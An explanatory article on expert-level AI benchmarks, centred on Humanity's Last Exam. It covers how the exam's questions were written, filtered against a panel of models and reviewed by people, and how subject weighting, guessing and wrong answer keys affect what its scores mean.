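# Expert-level "final exams" for comparing AI with human academic ability

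## What a final exam for AI is and where the idea came from

A final exam for artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad, expert-level academic test that its makers intend to be the last of its kind that AI systems will need. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a public set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Two American organisations released it in January 2025: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. *Nature* published an account of it in January 2026. Researchers use exams like these to compare AI systems with each other and, more ambitiously, with human experts.

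The systems are mostly language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. Many now handle images as well. Researchers compare them using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HLE's tasks are closed-ended questions, each with one short, checkable answer that the question's author settled in advance. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that 24% of the questions are multiple choice and that the rest call for an exact answer, such as a number or a name. A program can mark thousands of these responses overnight, but the format excludes much of academics' work, since nobody can mark a research proposal or a new reading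 of a poem against a one-line key.

Once the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, describes HLE as a response to this problem. Comparisons with human experts also bring up a broader and vaguer standard, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. Definitions of AGI differ, and the *Nature* paper does not claim that HLE tests for it. The paper states that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself indicate AGI or an ability to do research unaided.

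### Two questions from HLE

Two of the organisers' published sample questions give an idea of the difficulty. One, from ecology, is about hummingbirds, the only birds in their order with a small oval bone on each side of the body near the tail. The bone is a sesamoid, meaning that it sits inside a tendon, as the kneecap does. In the question, it is "embedded in the caudolateral portion of the expanded, cruciate aponeurosis" of a muscle that pulls the tail down. (An aponeurosis is a flat sheet of tendon, and this one is cross-shaped.) The candidate must give the number of paired tendons that the bone supports. This does not require a long chain of reasoning. The candidate knows the anatomy of this joint, works it out from close relatives, or guesses a small number.

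The other sample question, from linguistics, gives the Hebrew text of Psalm 104:7 and requires a list of every closed syllable, meaning one that ends in a consonant sound. The answer must follow the pronunciation of medieval readers in the Tiberian tradition, according to recent research by Geoffrey Khan and three other named scholars, rather than the textbook rules a first-year student of Hebrew might use. Much of the difficulty comes from the shewa, a sign that readers sometimes voiced as a short vowel and sometimes left silent. A silent shewa closes the syllable before it and a voiced one begins a new syllable, so the list changes with the pronunciation. Scholars have reconstructed that pronunciation partly from manuscripts in which Karaite Jews transcribed the biblical text.

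The hummingbird question is hard because it depends on one obscure fact, while the Hebrew question requires applying specialist scholarship carefully, word by word. The Hebrew question also names the scholars whose work the candidate must follow, which gives it a definite answer where specialists might otherwise disagree. Somebody already knows the answer to both questions, as is true of HLE as a whole.

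### Feigenbaum's game, and machines that sat human exams

Academic tests for machines are much older than language models. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (2003) recalled that Herbert Gelernter's early theorem-proving program had outscored all of the thousands of high-school students who took the same standardised test in plane geometry. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had spent his career on expert systems, programs that rival specialists in one narrow domain. His article contains the earliest clear proposal for testing a machine against the best people in an academic field.

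Feigenbaum began from the Turing test, the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to tell them apart. He liked the game but thought it forced the judge to assess every aspect of intelligence in a single verdict. A machine as good as Einstein at physical theory would fail if it handled ordinary language badly. In Feigenbaum's version, the players are still hidden, but the organisers pick three fields of natural science, engineering or medicine, for instance astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the human player and the judge are both members of the US National Academy. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague. The players may keep to the field's jargon, so that skill with everyday language does not decide the result. The organisers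 repeat the game with different pairs of academicians to make the statistics more reliable. The machine meets the challenge if, in one of the three fields, the judge cannot pick out the human reliably better than chance.

Feigenbaum's game has an advantage over HLE, because a judge who suspects a memorised answer can ask a follow-up question. One weakness, which Feigenbaum pointed out himself, is that a machine far better than any academician would lose, since its unheard-of theories and solutions would immediately reveal that it was a machine. The game can therefore detect a machine that matches the experts but not one that surpasses them. He guessed that if researchers worked seriously on the underlying problems, the journal's hundredth-anniversary issue, due around 2053, would carry some results from such an "ultraintelligent" computer. The game never became a regular contest. It needs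 eminent scientists for every round, and it produces a verdict, whereas developers wanted a number they could track from one model to the next.

An ordinary exam supplies that number, and two well-known projects used exams that people already sat. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, ran Project Halo. Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer novel questions across the sciences. *Digital dullard* (Cherry, 2005) dates the project's start to 2003. Vulcan gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook by hand, in formal rules that a program could reason with. It then set the programs unseen questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Vulcan had privately set the bar high, expecting to expose the technology's weaknesses, but all three systems performed at about the level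 of the median human candidate. One system's answers were good enough for a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, which earns credit at some leading universities, according to UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*. The same account puts the system well short of expert level and says it failed on questions where it had to solve a problem and then reflect on its own reasoning. *Project Halo Update* describes the next stage, in which Vulcan's researchers built a system called AURA so that specialists in physics, chemistry and biology could enter the knowledge themselves.

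Japan's Todai Robot project set a harder target, which was to get a program through the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo (Todai) by 2021. The National Institute of Informatics began the project in 2011 under the mathematician Noriko Arai. On a 2016 mock national university entrance test, the program scored 525 points out of 950, while human candidates averaged about 438. That score would have won it a place at many Japanese universities, though not at Tokyo. Arai's group dropped the original goal that year after concluding that the methods of the day could not achieve the reading comprehension needed for the remaining marks.

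Borrowed exams make it easy to compare AI with people because thousands of candidates have already sat the same paper or one like it. Readers can compare a score of 525 out of 950 with human results as soon as it appears. But examiners write these papers to rank teenagers, so the scores can't measure ability beyond that of a very good teenager.

### MMLU, GPQA and FrontierMath

A single language model could attempt every subject without anyone encoding a textbook first. In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues released Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) to measure how much models had picked up from their training text. The benchmark has nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. At first, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44% right, and most other models stayed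 close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU became the standard general-knowledge test for language models, and within four years the best of them were scoring around 90%.

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, was meant to be harder than earlier tests. Its name stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and its main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To check that the questions were Google-proof, the team gave them to skilled people from other fields, who had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. They got only 34% right, while experts in the relevant field got 65% and GPT-4 got 39%. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored PhD-level experts on the hardest subset.

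Epoch AI's FrontierMath, released in November 2024, covers only mathematics. It consists of several hundred unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Many would take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a program can check the answers. The leading models solved under 2% of the problems at release. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter.

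HLE drew on each of these benchmarks. The *Nature* paper on HLE lists GPQA and FrontierMath among the benchmarks that use expert-written questions on advanced academic material. It describes HLE as combining that approach and several rounds of review with the broad coverage of MMLU.

### The call of September 2024

Hendrycks had by then become director of the Center for AI Safety, and his own benchmark, MMLU, was the one that had most visibly become too easy for AI models. Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude models went from about 77% on MMLU in 2023 to nearly 89% a year later. Other models soon passed 90%.

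When a model scores 90%, less than a tenth of the test is left to separate it from better models, because some of the remaining questions have a wrong or ambiguous official answer. Even a perfect candidate would "miss" those. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. As models approach it, a gap of a point or two between them may reflect luck or agreement with the test's mistakes, and the score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. Policymakers could no longer use MMLU to learn how close AI had come to expert level.

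Hendrycks has given two accounts of what prompted the new project. In one, he showed MMLU questions to Elon Musk, whose company xAI he advised. Musk replied, according to Hendrycks's account to a newspaper, repeated in Fortune (2025), "These are undergrad level. I want things that a world-class expert could do." In the other, which he gave to Reuters, the trigger was o1, which OpenAI had previewed days before the public call for questions and which had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". The two accounts are broadly compatible. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the public call issued on 16 September 2024, mentioned questions already received from researchers at MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. Work had evidently begun before o1 appeared, and o1 made the announcement more urgent.

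The new model, o1, still did poorly on some tests. It scored only about 21% on one version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and some researchers told Reuters that planning and abstract reasoning were better measures of intelligence. Hendrycks answered that ARC's visual format made it less suited to language models, and that his exam would also require abstract reasoning. An academic exam was one of several ways to make a harder test, and the people who chose it had already built the most popular academic exam for AI.

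Scale AI sponsored the prizes and shared the other costs with the Center for AI Safety. The $500,000 pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper. The two organisers were close, and The New York Times' *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025) identifies Hendrycks as an adviser to Scale AI. The first release, in January 2025, held roughly 3,000 questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* records that the organisers fixed the public set at 2,500 in April, after hearing from readers about errors and removing questions that a web search could answer. The best models scored below 10% at first, and scores have risen steeply since.

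### What "last" was meant to claim

The name *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) suggests more than its makers claim. In the paper of the same name that accompanied the release, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present HLE as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind with broad subject coverage. They add that it may be the last academic exam models need, but that it is far from the last benchmark for AI. The reasoning is that once a model can answer the hardest questions that specialists in a hundred fields know how to pose and mark, another exam of the same type has little left to measure. Testers will then have to move on to open-ended work, where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

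Others interpreted "last" more broadly. The Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam*, following the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, took it to mean the last general-knowledge benchmark that humans would write and score. The scoring part was already out of date, since the organisers used a language model to mark the responses. Journalists preferred a more ominous reading, that people may soon be unable to write tests hard enough for AI. NextDraft's *Machine Learning Curve* repeats a line from the New York Times that attributes this argument to the exam's creators. *Don't Panic* (2026), from Texas A&M, a contributor's university, stressed that the name did not announce the end of human relevance.

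The version published in *Nature* made a more modest claim. Its title became *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the word "final" disappeared from the abstract. The main text gives the name Humanity's Last Exam only once, in brackets, as what HLE originally stood for. The paper gives no reason for the change. One of the hundreds of co-authors expressed surprise in *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, on Economist Writing Every Day, at finding the paper in the journal under a more generic title. The authors retain some of the original idea in the discussion, where they say they intend HLE to hasten a move towards more dynamic and open-ended benchmarks.

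The retreat was sensible, because the claim has not held up well when taken literally. The organisers maintain a successor, HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions so that researchers can use it once models reach the noise ceiling of the original. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* announced a new version on 17 September 2026, in which harder questions from the private reserve had replaced some easy ones. If this counts as maintenance of the same exam, the word "last" can stay, but it then describes a type of test that its makers keep renewing rather than a particular set of questions.

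### What the makers of such an exam have to get right

Making such an exam takes four steps in a fixed order, and a failure at any step spoils the later ones. The makers first need clear, original questions that models fail because they lack expertise, not because the wording contains a trick. The official answers must then be correct, which is hard to confirm when only a handful of people in the world could solve the question independently. Next, the questions and answers must stay secret, because a model that was trained on a question or finds the answer online during the test is showing memory or search skill. Finally, grading must be fair, even when the answers are short. Project Halo's chemists agreed on the ranking of the three systems, but UT Austin reports that some marked leniently and others harshly, so a system's score depended on who graded it.

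The next step is to get a human score for comparison. This is harder for HLE than it was for Halo and Todai Robot, which used exams that students already took. No class of students takes an exam that ranges from hummingbird tendons to Tiberian vowels, and no single expert could pass it, so somebody has to decide which people to test, on which questions and with what help. The last step is to interpret the result accurately, which means saying what a model that scores 50% or 90% can be trusted to do outside the exam.

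## Writing the questions and filtering them against current models

Before writing questions, the makers of an academic exam for AI have to decide which subjects to cover and how many questions to give each one. They also have to decide how much to test recall and how much to test reasoning, whether to use images, and whether to make the questions multiple-choice or have candidates supply their own answers. HLE's organisers considered a question only if the leading models of late 2024 got it wrong, a condition that no university exam has. This made the exam hard, but it also makes the early scores difficult to interpret.

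### Subjects and their weights

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* puts biology and medicine at 11%, computer science and AI at 10%, physics at 9%, chemistry at 7% and engineering at 4%. The humanities and social sciences together make up 9%, and a mixed group the remaining 9%. Contributors labelled their own questions, and Phan and colleagues list chess, poetry and classical ballet among the most popular subjects.

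The organisers deliberately favoured mathematics because they wanted problems that test deep reasoning, which they considered useful in many academic fields. Mathematics also suits the format because a mathematician can invent a new problem whose answer follows from the wording, so another mathematician can check it without a library or a laboratory. The drawback is that a score on "expert-level academic questions" largely measures performance in mathematics. The organisers acknowledge the tilt towards mathematics, science and engineering as a limitation.

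*SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P and the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a benchmark that spreads its questions more evenly across subjects. It has at least 50 questions in each of 285 graduate subfields, because its makers thought existing tests neglected fields such as agriculture and light industry. Mathematics accounts for 2,622 of its 26,529 questions, or about 10%. Science, engineering and medicine still make up 77% of the total, not far below the 82% in HLE. The team used a similar number of reference books for every subfield, but the sciences yielded more questions that met its standards. It rated 43% of the science questions as hard, but only 3 of the 674 history questions. Hard history questions tend to call for interpretation, which the closed-ended format excludes, so the format pushes an exam towards the sciences even when its makers try to cover subjects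 evenly.

The proportions matter because the overall score weights each subject's accuracy by its share of the questions. With HLE's shares, a model that improves by ten points in mathematics gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds 0.4. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order of two models even when their answers stay the same. The table shows four pairs of models, scored once with every question counting equally and once with every subject group counting equally. The SuperGPQA figures come from the benchmark's own results. For HLE, the right-hand column is the plain average of the eight subject scores that Phan and colleagues report for questions without images.

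| Exam | Model | Questions count equally (%) | Subject groups count equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | o3-mini (high) | 55.2 | 48.3 |
| SuperGPQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2 | 53.2 |
| SuperGPQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| SuperGPQA | GPT-4o | 44.4 | 48.8 |
| HLE, text only | o3-mini (high) | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| HLE, text only | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| HLE, text only | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 4.1 |
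| HLE, text only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 5.1 |

On SuperGPQA, OpenAI's o3-mini leads Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by seven points when all questions count equally, but trails it by almost five when all subjects count equally. o3-mini did much better in science (62% against 45%) and much worse in history (37% against 54%), and the benchmark has nearly fifteen times as many science questions as history questions. On HLE, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.1% and 10.4%. Weighting subjects equally reduces o3-mini's lead over DeepSeek-R1 from 4.9 points to 1.5.

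Equal weighting also has a drawback, because giving small subjects more influence gives luck more influence. HLE has only about a hundred engineering questions, so under equal weighting each counts roughly ten times as much as a mathematics question. Claude's apparent win over Gemini 1.5 Pro in the last two rows depends on engineering, where they differ by about half a dozen questions at most. Without engineering, the two are almost level, at 4.4% and 4.2%. No set of weights is neutral, so a historian who wants to know whether a model is useful would learn more from its humanities score than from the total.

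### Knowledge and reasoning

Scale AI says that HLE should test both depth of reasoning (for example, with world-class mathematics problems) and breadth of knowledge across subjects. A reasoning question can be entirely new, so a model cannot answer it by having read the solution. Knowledge questions cover what reasoning questions miss, because much of what a good anatomist or palaeographer knows cannot be worked out from first principles. But a wrong answer to a knowledge question shows only that the model lacked one fact, which it might be able to look up if it had access to a good library.

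HLE's rules allowed both problems that needed graduate-level expertise and questions about very specific topics, including "precise historical details, trivia and local customs". A question's subject label is a poor guide to which type it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, began with 144 HLE physics questions that had no images and required an exact answer. After reading them, the researchers kept the 99 they judged to need several steps of physical reasoning. The 45 they removed included questions of plain recall, such as the exponents on particular terms in little-known theories. If almost a third of the physics questions don't need extended reasoning, the share is probably higher in subjects such as history and anatomy.

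HLE-Diamond, a later, refined version of the exam, has 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm, which tests AI models, includes HLE-Diamond in its overall index. An even split is as arbitrary as any other, but readers know what makes up the total score. Evaluators can also report the two halves separately, which is more informative than any way of combining them.

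### Images and answer formats

About 14% of HLE's questions require an image as well as text. One sample question asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone, and another shows a chemical reaction as a diagram. Chemists, archaeologists and radiologists regularly work with images, so a text-only exam would miss part of their expertise. But a model can get these questions wrong by misreading the image, even if it knows the subject.

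Some models could not process images, so the published scores for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini cover only the text questions. This makes them slightly harder to compare with the other scores, but the difference was small, with o1 scoring 8.0% on the full exam and 7.8% on the text questions. The organisers also told reviewers to turn images into text wherever possible, even though they had noticed that this often helped models find the answer. This was the right instruction because, although it made some questions easier, it removed difficulty unrelated to academic ability.

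The choice between multiple choice and short answers has larger effects. A program can mark multiple-choice responses with almost no risk of error. The format also allows questions from current research that have no provable answer, because the contributor can ask which option is most plausible. However, a candidate can guess, rule out implausible options, or notice something in the options that gives the answer away. Short-answer questions remove these shortcuts but are harder to mark, because two correct formulas may look quite different.

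HLE's multiple-choice questions have at least five options each. *SuperGPQA* uses only multiple-choice questions, with an average of 9.67 options, which lowers the expected score from guessing to about 10%. To turn calculation problems from textbooks into multiple-choice questions, the team had to produce eight or nine believable wrong answers for each. It found that the students it had recruited were poor at judging whether machine-generated wrong answers were wrong.

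Adding options does not help much if a model can recognise the right one without reading the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examined this in legal multiple-choice tests. The researchers showed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options and filtered the questions until it scored 20.4% on those that remained. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, then picked the correct answer 51.5% of the time from the same options, also without seeing the question. The wording of the options still contained clues that only the stronger model could use. HLE's multiple-choice questions come from many authors and may contain fewer such clues, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any filter that relies on today's models. HLE-Diamond avoids the problem by using only open-answer questions.

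### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The HLE organisers required each submission to include the question, its answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, the subject, and the contributor's name and institution. The question had to be original, or at least a substantial synthesis of published material, and contributors could draw on unpublished research. It had to be precise, solvable and hard to look up, with a short answer that specialists would accept. The rules excluded proofs, essays, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Reviewers also rejected questions about what is ethical, and they could ask contributors to add a date to a legal question, since the law may change.

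The $500,000 prize pool covered 550 questions, so most accepted questions earned their writers only co-authorship. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to the exam. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

The organisers first tested each contributor's question on four AI models that could handle images: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested questions without images on two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview. A question requiring an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if no more than one model got it right.

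The looser rule for multiple choice makes sense because models can guess correctly. Suppose six models choose randomly and independently among five options. The chance that all six miss is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%, so a strict rule would discard almost three-quarters of the questions that no model could answer without guessing. Allowing one correct response would keep about 66% of them. The main text of the *Nature* paper describes the rule a little differently, as requiring models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two descriptions disagree for a five-option question with an image, because one correct response from four models is 25%, which is above the 20% expected from guessing.

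The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. An attempt could be a revision of an earlier question. For example, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the question's writer to change a detail, such as the number of options, to make this less likely. The success rate of about one in five therefore does not mean that four-fifths of the experts' ideas were too easy.

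Human reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed the 13,000 questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, in which reviewers scored it from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements to its author. A graduate-level question could earn a 4, and a challenging one that needed no advanced knowledge normally got a 3. A review took three to five minutes on average. Reviewers checked that the answer was plausible, but they did not have to solve the problem if that would take more than five minutes, so a question with a wrong official answer could pass both the models and the reviewers.

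About 6,000 candidate questions entered the second round. The organisers picked the most careful reviewers from the first round and gave them the earlier feedback and a new scale from 0 to 6. The top grade was for graduate-level or research-level questions, though the rubric was less strict outside the sciences, where a question only had to be challenging and interesting. Organisers or trained reviewers then approved each question individually. After later removals, the public exam has 2,500 questions, fewer than 4% of the original attempts, though the organisers also keep a private set.

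### What filtering does to the scores

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the questions that a chosen set of current models gets wrong. It guarantees a hard exam, at least for a while, and directs the experts' effort towards questions that can still tell models apart. Summer Yue of Scale AI said HLE was meant to identify gaps in AI's reasoning and so give researchers a roadmap. Selecting questions that models get wrong is a reasonable way to do that.

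The resulting score is a very poor measure of how far models are from human experts. If the organisers discard whatever the models can answer, the models will do badly on what remains, however much they know. A model could answer 90% of the hard questions that academics write and still start near zero on an exam made from the other 10%. The organisers state that the low scores are "partially by design". When HLE came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been on the panel, so their low scores show that the filter worked.

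The scores were above zero because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. The organisers could have retested the finished exam and removed every question that a panel model now got right, but they rightly left those questions in. Another round of removals would have pushed the panel's scores closer to zero without making the exam better.

The same inconsistency puts the panel models at a disadvantage against others. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in a pool of 1,000 correctly half of the time, and never gets the other 800 right. Its true score on the pool is 10%. During filtering it gets about 100 of the 200 right, and the organisers discard those. The exam now has 900 questions, including 100 that the model can still answer half of the time, so it scores about 50 out of 900, or 5.6%. An equally good model that was not on the panel, and whose 200 questions are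 independent of the first model's, would still score about 10%.

In practice the gap would be smaller, because models learn from similar text and tend to succeed on similar questions. If the outsider could answer exactly the same 200 questions, with the same reliability, its score would also fall to 5.6%. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how closely a new model resembles the panel, which the results don't show. DeepSeek-R1, which was not on the panel, scored 8.5% on text questions, where o1 scored 7.8%. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the penalty on o1 makes the two scores even less useful for ranking the models. Grok 2, from xAI, was also absent from the panel but scored only 3.0% on the full exam, below three of the models that the organisers had used as filters.

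Small improvements near zero are similarly hard to interpret. A rise from 3% to 5% could reflect more knowledge, a different set of lucky answers, or the model's absence from the filtering panel. According to the *Nature* paper, such changes "are not strongly indicative of progress". This caution applies much less to the later scores of 20% and above, which are too large for luck or the filter to explain.

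Filters also become outdated as models improve. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which introduces a test of knowledge about Taiwan, acknowledges that choosing questions that are hard for a fixed group of models "invites the charge of building an adversarial set". The researchers have since tested 108 models, and the best of them have moved beyond the intended range of difficulty. The researchers therefore publish a difficulty record for every question, so that anyone can make a new selection with current models. This is a useful precaution because a question's difficulty depends on which models are tested and when. HLE's filter likewise reflects the models of late 2024.

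### Blind guessing

The lowest scores on HLE mean little, because random guessing could produce higher ones. Multiple-choice questions with five or more options make up 24% of the exam. A program that picked an option at random on these and left every other question blank would, on average, get at most one in five of them right, or 4.8% of the whole exam (24% × 0.2). GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored below 4.8%.

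This figure is an upper limit, because some questions have more than five options. If every question had ten, guessing would score only 2.4%. Still, even if all of GPT-4o's correct answers were to multiple-choice questions, it got at most about 11% of those questions right. Guessing would get 11% right if there were about nine options per question.

The filter can make a capable model score worse than chance. Unlike a random guesser, a language model may consistently prefer a wrong option. If a question describes a rare exception to a well-known rule, for example, the model may apply the rule every time and choose the same wrong answer. The filter keeps such questions because models get them wrong. A score below chance is therefore a sign of selection and does not show that the model knows less than a random guesser.

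The first few points on HLE therefore do not measure any particular amount of knowledge. Panel models did better on multiple-choice questions than on exact-answer ones, so guessing may account for part of their small totals. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test, HLE-MultiChoice, that uses the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions and lets the model decline to answer. This discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores lower than declining to answer.

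### Whether the prizes rewarded obscurity

A contributor can get a question past the panel of six AI models by writing a deep problem, which takes skill and perhaps weeks of work. It is quicker to ask about a fact that appears in one monograph, word the question so that it suggests a wrong answer, or require a calculation too long to do without a computer. The panel's results look the same in every case. HLE gave contributors a reason to try the quicker methods, because a question had to get past the panel to earn them money or co-authorship.

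Phan and colleagues write that questions which "merely stump models are not necessarily high quality", since they may exploit a weakness of the models without testing advanced knowledge. They give this as the reason for the two rounds of human review. In the second round, the same low grade covered easy questions that models happened to miss and artificial difficulty, such as large calculations that needed a calculator or code that the model would have to run. The biggest prizes went to the questions that the organisers judged best, so a contributor could not win $5,000 just by confusing a model.

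The rules were much less strict about obscurity. The instructions to reviewers allowed trivia, riddles and a handful of film and television questions, provided they were hard enough. A question below graduate level could also be acceptable if the models failed it. The requirement that a web search should not produce the answer made knowledge questions more obscure, because most of the facts left after excluding those that are easy to find and those that the models can already recall are obscure. Reasoning questions avoid this problem because a new question can be unsearchable and still use only ideas that every specialist knows.

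The organisers can fairly defend some obscure questions. They wanted to test knowledge that contributors had gained from their own experiments and that is not readily available on the internet. An experienced chemist knows which reactions fail in practice, and a good exam of expertise should test that kind of knowledge if it can. The hummingbird question is harder to defend because, although it tests real anatomy, an excellent ornithologist could easily not know the answer, so an examiner would learn little from it about a candidate's ability.

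In the physics sample examined in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, more than two-thirds of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, so the prizes did not fill that part of the exam with trivia. But the researchers later dropped 11 more questions, some because they were physically ill-posed or contradicted themselves. Three described an imaginary universe whose rules were too loose to determine a single answer. Models are likely to miss questions like these, and a reviewer with five minutes may well let them through.

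Other organisers still pay people to find what models get wrong. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a competition with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Humanity's First Exam tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. A prize for failures suits that aim, since any failure on an easy question is worth knowing about. An exam of expertise needs questions that models get wrong but a good specialist would get right because of their expertise. The panel of models could not check whether specialists would do so, so HLE relied on brief human reviews.

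## Checking that the official answers are right

HLE's organisers chose questions in a way that made mistakes more common in the answer key, the list of official answers used for marking. They kept the questions that a panel of models got "wrong", which included any that the models solved correctly but were marked wrong on because the key was mistaken. In a university exam, students who lost marks would soon report such a mistake to the examiner, but models don't.

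### How filtering collects wrong answers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the filter can raise the share of questions with a wrong key. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, of which 500 (5%) have a wrong key. The filter keeps 490 of these (98%), because it discards one only when a model happens to make the same mistake as the question's author. It also keeps 1,425 of the 9,500 sound questions (15%), the ones that are too hard for the models. The share with a wrong key therefore rises from 5% to about 26% (490 out of 1,915).

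Better models make this problem worse. If the panel were strong enough to filter out 95% of the sound questions, 475 of them would remain alongside the same 490 bad ones, and more than half of the exam's official answers would be wrong. When organisers filter an old pool of questions again with newer models to keep the exam hard, the share of wrong official answers is likely to rise each time.

Nobody knows the real values for HLE. The invented numbers give a pass rate of 19%, close to HLE's own rate of 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts, but many other combinations would give the same rate. The share of wrong answer keys also depends on what human reviewers catch afterwards. If they found half of the 490 bad questions and wrongly rejected none of the sound ones, about 15% of the remaining keys would still be wrong.

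The five-minute limit that Phan and colleagues describe made it hard for HLE's reviewers to find even half of the wrong answers. The questions that every model got wrong often took the longest to check. The prizes and co-authorships also gave contributors little reason to doubt a question once it had passed the filter.

The organisers knew about this weakness and asked the public to report errors after the first release. They checked each report, consulting the question's author where that helped. This "bug bounty" closed on 21 March 2025, and according to Scale AI the organisers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. A bounty only finds mistakes in questions that people try. Thousands of readers can check a probability puzzle, but very few can check a question about hummingbird tendons, so a lack of complaints about a specialist question is weak evidence that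 its official answer is right.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the first large outside check in July 2025. It had tried its agent on HLE's chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then had specialists check the official answers to the text-only questions in those subjects against published research. Its announcement, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of them, plus or minus 3.7 points.

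One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first produced that year. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each of which decayed almost at once. Theory also predicts that oganesson would be a solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so it may be neither a gas nor noble. Oganesson does sit in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, but a chemist who answered "radon" would have a better case and still be marked wrong. A well-informed model would probably give the same answer and also be marked wrong, so the filter was bound to keep the question.

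The organisers replied with three lower figures in a revised version of their paper. They had recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of about 200 questions in full. The first round showed which kinds of question tended to be faulty, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or repaired similar ones. A second round, on a fresh sample, gave an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. For a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions that FutureHouse had proposed, the organisers used several reviewers per question and found a rate of about 18%. That rate was 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

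Part of the difference comes from the mix of subjects. The 15.4% estimate is for an exam that is 41% mathematics, while FutureHouse looked only at chemistry and biology, where an answer can depend on the species, the temperature or which of two conflicting papers one believes. The estimate also has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, because it is based on about 200 questions, so the true rate could be close to 20%.

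Most of the rest comes from the decision rule, which sets how many objections it takes to count a question as disputed. The organisers' 18% and 25% come from the same questions and reviewers and differ only in this rule. Suppose a key is right and each of three reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to it. The chance that at least one objects is 14%, but the chance that two or more do is less than 1%. A single-objection rule therefore raises many false alarms. It also catches errors that a majority would miss, because the lone objector may be the only one who knows the relevant experiment. The organisers report the reverse case, in which one reviewer confirmed an answer by finding a decades-old paper that the others did not know about. Reviewers can both object wrongly and miss errors, so the true rate on this subset could be above or below 18%.

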